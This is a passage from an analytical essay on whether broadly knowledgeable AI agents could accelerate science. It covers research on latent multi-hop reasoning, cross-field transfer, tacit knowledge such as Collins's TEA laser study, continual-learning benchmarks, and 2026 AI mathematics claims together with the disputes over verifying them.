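Three months later, *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) made this result look less secure. Zhang and Chen point out that controlled studies of this kind train a model to predict only the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token of a text. They built a set of made-up facts in which the linking item, B, never appeared in any chain during training. A standard transformer and a looped one both answered almost none of the test questions. Zhang and Chen then tested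 a new looped design that feeds B into the second pass as if it were a word in the text. Two of its three versions answered almost perfectly, but only when trained on answers alone. When the model was trained on every token, its accuracy rose and then declined, even though it could still recall both facts.

Larger commercial models showed the same weakness earlier. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) further trained four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 693 invented chains about married couples. In one chain, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in a city named Showing. For 450 of the chains, the models also saw the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with its answer. For the other 243, they saw only the separate facts. The models recalled those facts perfectly, but did no better than chance when they had to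 answer the combined question immediately.

Balesni and colleagues tried two fixes on a smaller model, and neither worked. In one, they made the model store the first facts in its earlier layers and the second facts in later ones, so that it could look them up in the right order. In the other, they rewarded it for representing the linking person partway through its processing.

But Balesni and colleagues also found that models could join two facts without writing anything down when both had appeared in the same training document, when both were in the prompt, or when one was invented and the other came from the model's original training. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. The success with facts in the prompt seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu's result, but they used finished commercial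 models and trained them on questions of this kind.

Tests on real facts are harder to interpret. One test question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Her name may have appeared so often near "United States" in a model's training data that the model gets the answer right without working out the year. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore left out questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

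### Writing it down, or looking it up

Models fail much less often when they can write out their steps, a practice known as chain of thought. In the tests by Balesni and colleagues, the same models that were guessing about Russ's spouse became quite accurate when they could first write that Russ is married to Hay. They then needed to recall only a single fact about Hay. Some researchers are trying to get the same benefit without the written text. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) reports that a model that learned to do its intermediate steps internally was nearly as accurate on two-hop questions as with chain of thought.

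Retrieval also helps. A program searches a database and adds what it finds to the prompt, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it stored in training. If the search finds both facts, it creates one of the conditions under which commercial models could combine them.

An agent that can write and search can therefore answer many questions that its underlying model would get wrong if it had to reply at once. Noticing a new connection is different from answering a two-hop question, because the question already specifies which facts to connect, such as who Russ's spouse is and where that spouse was born. Nobody in 1985 could have asked such a question about fish oil and Raynaud's without already suspecting the answer. If models reliably combined stored facts without writing them out, they might make some unexpected connections during other work, as people do. If they mostly combine facts that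 are in the text they are working with, each promising pair has to be put there first, which requires a deliberate search, either from a known problem or over random pairs as Gwern proposes.

The arithmetic behind Weitzman's model of growth makes it hard to search every pair of ideas. The earlier example of 300 fields with 1,000 ideas each gave 45 billion pairs. If the generator and critic together cost one cent per pair (an invented figure), a single pass would cost $450 million, which a large company could afford. But even if the critic approved only one pair in a million, people would have 45,000 ideas to look into. Most of those ideas would be worth the time only if the critic were far better than the judges in the ranking experiment.

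Starting from a known problem takes much less work than undirected search. An agent that wants to help patients with Raynaud's can list what is unusual about their blood and search for anything that changes it. This search would have found fish oil. It needs only a person, or another program, to choose the disease. So an agent could do useful cross-field work without undirected search, provided that the valuable connections mostly lead to problems people already recognise. It would miss connections that answer questions nobody has thought to ask.

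### Does learning one field help with another?

Knowledge can cross between fields when a system joins facts from each, or when training in one subject makes it better at another.

In *Building an AI Polymath*, the astrophysicist Ho (2026) argues for "polymathic" models, which would learn from the data of many sciences at once. She founded a research collaboration that builds them, so she has an interest in the outcome. Her models take in simulations and instrument readings as well as text, because she thinks the scientific literature alone is not enough for real discoveries.

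Ho describes a simple test of whether knowledge transfers between fields. Researchers train one model on field A and then on field B, and another on field B alone, using the same total computing for each. If the first model is better at B, learning A helped. In small tests and some medium-sized ones, models that began with simulations of biological fluids or oceans became better at fluid problems in aerodynamics or astrophysics.

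This is real transfer, since oceans and clouds of gas in space are studied in different fields. But it is close to the easiest possible case, because fluids obey the same conservation laws everywhere. Ho recommends starting with fluid dynamics and astrophysics partly because they share such structure. The tests don't show that learning about oceans would help a model with genetics or contract law. Ho acknowledges that nobody has a rigorous way to measure how much knowledge passes between disciplines, and she treats the idea that breadth improves specialised work as a hypothesis that needs testing.

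For language models the evidence is more indirect. Jedlička contrasts them with older scientific AI, which rarely worked beyond the problem it was built for. A single language model can now help both chemists and historians. However, rising scores on Humanity's Last Exam don't prove that learning chemistry makes a model better at history, because newer models may have had more and better training in both. Testing this would require running Ho's comparison with two large models that differ only in whether their training data included chemistry. Even the relatively small 8-billion-parameter models in Allen-Zhu's study cost about $100,000 each to train, so doing this at full size for many pairs of fields would be extremely expensive.

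A system's abilities can also be very uneven. *A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in October 2025, proposed measuring general intelligence by adapting psychological tests designed for people. It divides general intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and perception. A score of 100% means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, though newer models have since superseded that figure.

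The pattern behind those totals may stay useful longer than the totals themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues call it "jagged" because the models were good at tasks that depend on knowledge and very weak at others, above all at storing new long-term memories. This is the amnesia that Gwern describes. An agent that finds a link between two fields on Monday cannot use it on Tuesday unless the agent, or the software around it, has kept a record. Because the ten weights are equal, a system could score 90% with no long-term memory.

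AI's usefulness also varies between similar tasks. DeBardeleben cites research in which AI assistance improved people's work on one task and worsened it on a similar one, and concludes that each part of a scientific workflow needs its own test. The same caution should apply to transfer between fields. An agent may apply methods from physics very well in chemistry but badly in medicine, and its average score would hide the difference. Such an agent could still set off a single burst of discovery, though probably not a lasting rise across science.

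### What happens after the first few hundred ideas?

In *Graph-Native Reinforcement Learning Enables Traceable Scientific Hypothesis Generation through Conceptual Recombination*, Pal, Sourav and colleagues (2026) trained language models to draw a graph before proposing a hypothesis. The graph's points are concepts, and its lines are relationships between them, such as one thing causing another. On 100 open-ended questions from materials science and mechanics, the trained models scored 40% to 65% higher than the original models, mostly because their reasoning was easier to trace. Their ideas also covered two to three times as wide a range of meanings.

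Pal and colleagues then let the system keep extending its graph for up to 2,000 iterations. According to DeBardeleben, it kept adding distinct concepts throughout, but after a few hundred iterations the new concepts were no further from the starting point than earlier ones. New links between distant concepts continued to appear.

Extra computing kept producing connections in this experiment, which supports the scenario, and connections between distant concepts are the kind a specialist is most likely to miss. But the boundary counts against the idea that an agent could start from what people know and keep moving outwards. DeBardeleben suggests that a new starting point, or an experiment, may eventually be more useful than another iteration. A human-complete agent could easily find new starting points, since it could begin again in every field it knows.

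The experiment also measured distance between meanings, which roughly indicates whether an idea is original but not whether it is true. For example, an earlier program proposed a connection between curcumin and cystic fibrosis, which are also far apart in meaning, but that connection had already done badly in clinical trials.

### Can joining old ideas produce new ones?

Some critics think even an agent that could find every useful link between existing concepts would miss the most important discoveries, because those require concepts nobody has yet.

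Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued in March 2025 that AI was not creating new knowledge. According to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Creating New Knowledge, Hugging Face Co-Founder Says* (2025), he said it was doing "manifold filling", or filling in the blanks between known facts. He thought a real breakthrough would need a system that questions its own training data and asks questions nobody expected. Unless AI research changed direction, he expected it to produce "yes-men on servers" and no new Einstein. His claim that AI creates no new knowledge no longer holds after the mathematical results of 2026, but his worry about unexpected questions largely stands, because people had posed the problems.

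Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* illustrates the objection with a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s, which seemed to invent mathematical concepts by combining and varying simpler ones. It reportedly rediscovered prime numbers, but many of its concepts turned out to be implicit in the way he had written the mathematics into the program. According to the essay, most of today's systems have a similar limit because they learn by reducing their errors on data already sorted into categories. They become very good at predicting within those categories, but their training doesn't reward replacing them. The essay argues that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted every one of them without ever finding radio, which came out of Maxwell's simpler and more general equations.

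The best reply is in the essay's own account of Darwin. He used concepts from Charles Lyell's geology and the idea of competition for resources from Thomas Malthus's economics to arrive at a principle that explained the diversity of species. Natural selection was a new concept in biology, and a good part of it came from other fields. If many new concepts begin this way, joining ideas and inventing them are two stages of the same work, and an agent that knows geology, economics and biology has a better chance of finding new concepts than a biologist does.

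Einstein is a harder case for the enthusiast, because his advance came less from importing a concept from another field than from discarding the ether, the invisible medium that physicists believed must carry light. Lord Kelvin, the most senior physicist in Britain, had declared the ether the one thing in physics that was certain. A language model trained on all the physics of 1904 would have encountered that opinion in many forms, and it is easy to imagine the model agreeing with it, like one of Wolf's yes-men.

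It would also have had trouble judging Einstein's theory. Hendrik Lorentz had a rival theory that kept the ether, and at first both explained the known experiments about equally well. Einstein's theory showed its value later, through consequences such as the equivalence of mass and energy. A critic that scored the two theories by their fit with the evidence could not have chosen between them. It would have needed to prefer the simpler theory or work out the consequences of each. An agent that can run many long calculations at once might be rather good at working out consequences.

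Even if a system formed a new concept, people might not be able to read it. Ho notes that large models may be able to learn laws of nature from data without having those laws built in. She would extract such a law by translating the network's calculations into ordinary equations, a process called symbolic distillation, but nobody has yet done this for a complete transformer.

A one-off burst could come entirely from combining existing ideas. The objection is much stronger against a lasting higher pace or a cascade, because a field that never gains new concepts will eventually run out of combinations worth making, though Pal's experiment suggests this could take a while.

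Researchers sometimes miss a discovery because they lack knowledge from outside their field, though they may seem to lack imagination. In the mid-nineteenth century, the physician William Farr found that cholera deaths in London were more common on low ground. Like most of his colleagues, he believed foul air caused disease, and he thought it collected there. In fact, the low districts were closer to the contaminated Thames. Asimov Press argues that an AI trained on Farr's records would have found subtler patterns of the same kind and still missed the cause. That is probably right for a system that had only Farr's records. A system that also had maps of the river and a list of where each household drew its water could have found the cause by combining these records, without a new concept. If nobody had made such a list, the agent could at most have suggested that someone make one.

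## What would a system that had read everything still not know?

William Farr's cholera records did not show where each London household got its water, so he could not have learned this by rereading them. The agent asked to design a ten-year drug implant would soon find similar gaps in what it had read.

Imagine a system that has read every paper and patent on implants and is designing a new one from a polymer. It still doesn't know how firmly a surgeon presses when placing an implant, because surgeons learn that with their hands. A company may have tried the same polymer years ago and dropped it without publishing the failure, and the supplier may keep part of the polymer's recipe secret. Only the technician knows that the oven for curing the prototype runs a few degrees hot. Nobody knows what the scar tissue will do in the ninth year, because nobody has had such an implant that long.

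Only the surgeon's touch is strictly tacit knowledge, though people sometimes use the term for all of this. The technician could explain the oven in one sentence if asked.

### Knowing without being able to tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell". Someone who rides a bicycle well may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or a completely wrong one. Polanyi argued that she relies on many small movements while attending to the ride as a whole. To describe the movements, she would have to attend to them instead, and if she did that completely, she could no longer ride.

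People can teach one another to cycle, but Polanyi argues that they still can't put everything they know about it into words. The teacher's instructions always leave a gap, which the pupil closes by intelligent effort, discovering something the teacher was unable to tell him. Polanyi thinks the same happens when a medical student who has learned the symptoms of a disease from a textbook has to recognise it at the bedside.

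A machine may still be able to learn such things. Polanyi allows that studies of movement can uncover part of what a skilled person does. Software now learns two of his other examples, recognising faces and classifying insects, from labelled photographs without anyone writing down the rules. But it needs the photographs, and a library of textbooks would not be enough.

### The laser that nobody could build from the papers

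In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a powerful new gas laser, the TEA laser. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) studied seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried.

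The skill spread through visits, telephone calls and people changing jobs. Of the 12 transfers of information that Collins traced, four involved somebody going to work at another laboratory for a while. Every laboratory that taught others had a working laser. In two cases, scientists described failing to learn from a person who had all the particulars but had never built a laser.

Collins's details suggest that this had several causes, although it looks like a skill that can't be put into words. Some scientists held things back, and one told Collins that he had always told the truth, but not the whole truth. Others answered every question but volunteered nothing, so visitors missed whatever they hadn't thought to ask about.

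In other cases the teachers didn't know what mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. One developer had four conflicting theories of how his lasers worked. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that it had to follow them exactly, and found the machining impossible. Meanwhile, a second laboratory filed the shapes roughly by hand and a third used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of their lasers worked.

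Banister rail would do, but nobody had put that ordinary fact in a paper. An editorial in Nature describes a similar case, in which Western researchers spent years trying lubricants on a thread to match a Russian group's results, then realised that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. A system that had read everything would know these two facts because both stories are now in print, but it would not know the equivalent facts about most other experiments.

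Collins says the field he chose probably suited his argument unusually well, because it was new and its missing knowledge showed up in visible objects. He doesn't claim that written instructions could never be enough. A later article on the laser included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. One American laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning the authors to check the measurements.

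MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, extend the argument to a much larger technology. They argue that designing nuclear weapons also depends on knowledge that exists only in people. If the designers retired without passing it on, the textbooks would survive, but anyone starting again would have to partly reinvent the technology rather than simply copy it. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they add that designers insisted their huge computer programs had not removed the need for human judgement. The designers were not neutral judges of their own importance. Even taken at face value, the argument is only that lost knowledge would be slow to recreate, not that it would be gone for good.

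### The Model T

Carl Benedikt Frey relies on the same kind of knowledge when he objects to I. J. Good's "last invention" in Arab News' *Will artificial general intelligence really be the ‘last invention’?*. He thinks Good's argument assumes that all relevant information can be put into words or data. He also gives an example of a weak link, the space shuttle Challenger, which had excellent engines and software but broke apart in 1986 because a small rubber seal failed in the cold.

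Frey disputes that assumption with the example of the Ford Model T. He argues that the car's design mattered less than how Ford organised production, which is what the foreign delegations came to see. Toyota's production system was hard to copy for a similar reason, since it depended on the routines and culture of the people running it. Frey adds that industries would not crowd into places like Silicon Valley if knowledge travelled easily.

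The Model T is a slightly awkward example for Frey, because if the delegations learned what they came for, the know-how could be picked up by watching. Industries may also crowd together to be near investors and customers. His point that the knowledge is dispersed and local is harder to answer. A factory's workers solve new problems every day, so what an agent learned there last year is partly out of date, and much of it may be useless in the factory next door.

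### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether advice from AI can make up for missing laboratory experience. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had spent at most two weeks doing this kind of laboratory work. For eight weeks the participants worked alone, without teaching or a protocol, on five tasks such as measuring small volumes of liquid and keeping human cells alive. Together the tasks model the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025.

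Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group.

We can't conclude much from numbers this small. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After seeing the results, they combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success up to a quarter less likely, or more than twice as likely. The AI group did get further through the procedures, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

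The trial supports Polanyi in one respect, because both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any language model. Seeing someone handle cells probably teaches things that a written answer leaves out. But 55.3% of the internet group and 68.8% of the AI group managed to culture cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a mentor because it requires sterile technique and an eye for healthy cells. The models were least useful in a DNA assembly task, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. Those are mistakes in knowledge that can be written down, so a lack of tacit knowledge can't fully explain the low completion rate.

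These results are weak evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools built for biology make far fewer of the kinds of errors that held participants back. They also did not test experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. An undergraduate typing questions into a laptop is a poor stand-in for an agent that directs trained technicians or controls the equipment itself.

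### Could the agent learn on the job?

An enthusiast might reply that the agent can also take data directly from instruments, watch videos, operate robots and learn from its own failed attempts.

It can also ask people. In Collins's study, nearly every laboratory preferred to share information with those who had something to offer in return, and an agent with expert command of every field would have a great deal to offer. It would also be a good teacher, because it could answer every enquiry without stopping work. One of the laser's inventors said that his development programme stopped for a whole year because so many people wanted him at conferences and lectures. But competitors would have the same reasons to keep secrets from the agent as from one another.

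Learning from its own attempts would be harder. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don't learn on their own* reports an argument by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik that learning by observation cannot distinguish correlation from causation, while learning by action can but needs an enormous number of attempts. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, adds that developers can only supply that many attempts if a task is "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies of a model can practise it in identical simulations. Programming is grindable, but buying things from a real online shop is not, because the shop will detect and block the bots. Building lasers is presumably even less grindable, since every attempt uses up metal and takes someone a week.

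So the agent would have to learn a lot from a few attempts after its developers have finished training it. The amnesia that Gwern describes makes this difficult. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the amnesia is hard to fix because adjusting a model's parameters to teach it something new tends to overwrite what it had already learned. An agent can still keep notes or include its earlier work in its prompt.

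*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. General knowledge doesn't reveal these conventions, so the agent has to work them out and remember them. Halfway through, the testers rename tables and change formats, which makes some of the agent's notes wrong.

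They compared each system's average score when it kept its experience with its score when it started every question afresh:

share of possible gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, it has captured 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. The best system in the study captured an average of 25.4% of the possible gain across six fields. It kept its whole history in the prompt, and it beat programs designed to manage an agent's memory. A common failure was to form a wrong belief early and stick to it despite feedback, which would be a serious fault in a scientist.

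Newer models have replaced the ones in that study, but AI still had difficulty learning on the job in October. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 professional tasks, each a series of five assignments that build on earlier ones. The best system, Anthropic's Opus 5 running in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks. Across 17 systems, feedback and a second try raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points. These scores partly reflect how hard the work is, because a system that fails one assignment isn't given the next.

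Other work from 2026 is more favourable to the scenario. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a method for extracting reusable lessons from the experience models accumulate in use, which it says developers discard. The method produced substantial improvements over successive rounds. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), the experience one agent had stored was still valuable when researchers gave it to a different model. A physicist who wanted to teach others to build a TEA laser had to receive visitors or send a colleague. If agents can pass on what they learn by copying a file, only one of them has to acquire each skill. Copying would not help much with knowledge that applies in only one place, such as a fact about a particular oven.

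### Expensive knowledge and knowledge beyond reasoning

An agent may lack knowledge because it is expensive to get or because no amount of thinking would produce it. The implant shows that these are separate problems.

| What the agent lacks | Could reasoning alone supply it? | Another way to get it |
|---|---|---|
| The surgeon's touch | Partly, if simulations are good enough | Video, force sensors, practice with a robot |
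| The company's unpublished failure | Sometimes, if known theory predicts it | Ask the company, or repeat the test |
| The supplier's secret recipe | Sometimes, by reinventing it | Buy a licence |
| The oven's true temperature | No | A thermometer |
| The scar tissue in year nine | Not with present theory | Wait, or find a faster test that predicts it |

The oven's temperature is easy to measure but can't be worked out by reasoning. A good enough chemist might work out the secret recipe, even though it is hard to obtain. Something similar happened with the laser. The Canadian laboratory kept its work secret for two years, but according to Collins, a British and a French laboratory were at most six months behind it in building the more advanced version.

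Publishing negative results would help with the second row. DeBardeleben argues that these records would save later systems from repeating the work if they include the conditions of each test. At the moment, an agent would have to rediscover many failures by running the tests again.

The scar tissue is the worst case because the answer is slow to get and impossible to deduce. DeBardeleben considers the objection that very capable agents would also make it easier to choose experiments and check results. He accepts this for the reasoning involved, but adds that "an unmade measurement is unavailable to a model". A better theory would reduce the number of measurements needed, and a brilliant agent might find one that lets a six-month test predict the ninth year. But the agent would still need patients, instruments and time to check some of those predictions against real implants before a surgeon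 could trust them.

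## What has AI discovered where no laboratory is needed?

In mathematics and in the design of algorithms (step-by-step methods for computing something), an AI system can invent a candidate and test it on the same computer. It doesn't have to wait years for a biological result or work around undocumented details of laboratory equipment. If an agent with expert command of every field can set off a cascade of discovery anywhere, it should happen in these fields first.

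Two early programs show how the loop works. In FunSearch, a language model writes small programs and an automatic evaluator scores them. DeBardeleben credits it with the largest improvement in 20 years to one bound in the cap set problem, the problem of how many points one can choose with no three on a line. AlphaEvolve, a later system of the same kind, found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best method for the previous 56 years needed 49. In both cases people chose the problem when they wrote the evaluator.

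A third example concerns networks. Suppose each computer in a network can have at most three cables, and a message must reach any computer from any other in at most two hops. The network can have at most ten computers, because each one reaches at most three others directly and six more through them (1 + 3 + 6). A network of ten exists, but for most larger numbers of cables and hops, nobody knows the largest possible network. Mathematicians keep a public table, called the degree–diameter table, of the largest known network for 126 combinations of cables and hops.

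DeBardeleben counted 192 replaced records across 80 of the 126 cells in the table's log for 2026, up to 7 October. The increase coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted search, but he warns that the historical log is incomplete and that the count doesn't establish that AI was the cause. Those 80 cells changed more than twice each on average, so people were often beating records only a few months old. Each new network may have given the next search a better start, or several groups may simply have been searching at once. Every cell has a ceiling, like the ten computers above, so the improvements must eventually stop.

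### What a Lean check settles

Checking a proof is harder than counting cables. Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by reading them, which is slow and sometimes misses errors. A Lean formalisation is a proof written in the Lean computer language so that software can check it. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and then the proof, and a small program confirms that each line follows from earlier lines and a few basic axioms.

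Until very recently this work was "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). AI has made it much quicker, which matters because a model that produces hundreds of proofs would otherwise need hundreds of expert readers.

If the file passes with no skipped steps and no extra axioms, the theorem it states is true. But the software can't check whether that is the theorem that was announced, so somebody has to read the definitions and compare them with the announcement. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes a batch of ten results from OpenAI. The release listed the main Lean statements, so a reader could compare twelve statements instead of studying 249 pages.

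A passing Lean file doesn't show that the written proof it came from is correct either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. A user who saw only that the file had passed might have continued to believe that the written proof was correct.

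Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and no program can do it. But their theorem covers all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent two careful people from comparing one paper with one Lean file.

### Points one unit apart

The best example of a discovery that came from breadth of knowledge is the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. In 1946 he asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than n. On 20 May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements with about n^(1 + δ) such pairs, where δ is a small fixed number above zero.

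The model used tools from algebraic number theory on a question in discrete geometry. The classic arrangement is a square grid, which can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced these with infinite class field towers, which are endless chains of ever larger number systems. It then used Golod–Shafarevich theory, a piece of abstract algebra, to show that suitable towers exist. Nine mathematicians checked the argument line by line before OpenAI released it.

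Few geometers would have thought of those towers, so this is real transfer between fields. The fields were already fairly close, though, since the Gaussian integers belong to number theory and people had used them on this problem for decades. The model also didn't come up with the question, which was famous and 80 years old.

### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that the answer is yes. Its model had described a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches until its speed grows without limit.

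People made most of the strategic decisions, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had fallen, OpenAI's staff set a newly trained model to work on all the open ones. They asked some groups of agents to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. They also set easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours.

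The staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target, moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to share each group's most useful insights with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours on the Lean version. The agents had exchanged 2.7 million messages on this problem.

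The vortex needs a smooth outside force to drive it, which the official problem allows. The result leaves open whether a fluid can break down without such a force.

Breadth seems to have mattered less here than in the unit distance problem. *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach, called "forcing", for fluid equations. Mathematicians also knew a solution was close. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone agreed this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. The agents added an enormous amount of skilled work to the specialists' existing approach.

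Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were taking a similar approach. The night before OpenAI's announcement, they released a proof for the Euler equations with an outside force. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and then adopted their method. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied using their prompts, models or proof, and OpenAI acknowledged that they had solved the forced Euler problem first. But it also wrote that it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. In a passage quoted on Willison's blog, Buckmaster says he asked about training and got no answer.

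An outsider can't settle the dispute. But even by OpenAI's account, the effort began because of a rumour about what other people had solved, so it is weak evidence that an AI system can tell which problems are ready to be solved.

In October, Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's 166-page paper with its Lean code and found mismatches. In one lemma, the paper controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and so proves something weaker. In a second place, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

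Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI confirmed the discrepancy. The company's explanation is that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Anders Hansen, one of the three critics, thinks the Lean code contains a solution. The main result therefore seems correct, but readers can't rely on the Lean check to confirm any particular step in the paper.

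### A batch of 4,000 problems

The October batch is better evidence of how often such attempts succeed than a single famous proof. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, and DeBardeleben reports that it produced 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families of related results. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family answered one problem (a rough assumption), the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and the others may contain errors.

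On that rough estimate most attempts failed, which the announcements of individual breakthroughs did not show. A 9% success rate can still produce a large burst of results, because mathematics has thousands of open problems. But a list of known problems gets shorter as models solve them, so the pace will slow unless the models improve or somebody finds new questions worth asking.

### Three claims on one day

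On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, in mathematics, computer science and physics.

The mathematical result is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how waves spread out over time. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that, according to OpenAI, the proof also settles two other conjectures in every dimension. One is the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a thin needle needs to point in every direction. Mathematicians had previously confirmed it only up to three dimensions.

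Here one result led to others, but mathematicians had already worked out how these conjectures were linked. The extra results came with the first and did not make later research faster.

The result in computer science is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every condition in a long list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With n variables there are 2ⁿ choices. Some methods are faster than trying them all, but the hypothesis was that the worst-case running time of any method must still grow exponentially with n. The running time of OpenAI's algorithm grows more slowly, and the algorithm also counts the solutions.

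Anthropic published a separate disproof within hours. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026), each company dates its model's discovery to 16 October, and Anthropic says its model found the core algorithm without human input. If these self-reported dates are right, they suggest that any sufficiently strong model could have found the result by then. That would fit a one-off burst well, since both models would have been drawing on the same backlog.

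Neither algorithm is useful in practice. The disproof would matter mainly because hundreds of earlier papers assume the hypothesis to show limits on how fast some problem can be solved. Those results would lose their support. Reopening these questions would create work for the field in the short run, though some of that work may lead to faster algorithms.

Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than OpenAI's paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT. On 3 December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still described both disproofs as claims.

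### Does Yang–Mills theory exist?

OpenAI's third result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The theory's predictions match experiments extremely well, but mathematicians have wanted a proof that it is well defined without approximations. Such a proof is the first half of another Millennium problem. The second half, the "mass gap", is to show that the theory predicts no massless particles.

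OpenAI claimed only the first half, and it gave its 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists before publishing it. Mint reports that the committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem. The members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

The committee's later statement shows why people still have to read the theorem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) write in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was a bit too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They had to devise stronger tests, which the submission passed. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction. On 25 November, after criticism of the secrecy, they released all their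 remaining material, marked as unassessed.

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, thinks OpenAI's claim is extremely misleading. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he points out that the official text of the prize problem excludes "weak existence", which roughly means showing that a series of approximations has some limit while proving little about the limit itself. He says OpenAI's proof is of this kind.

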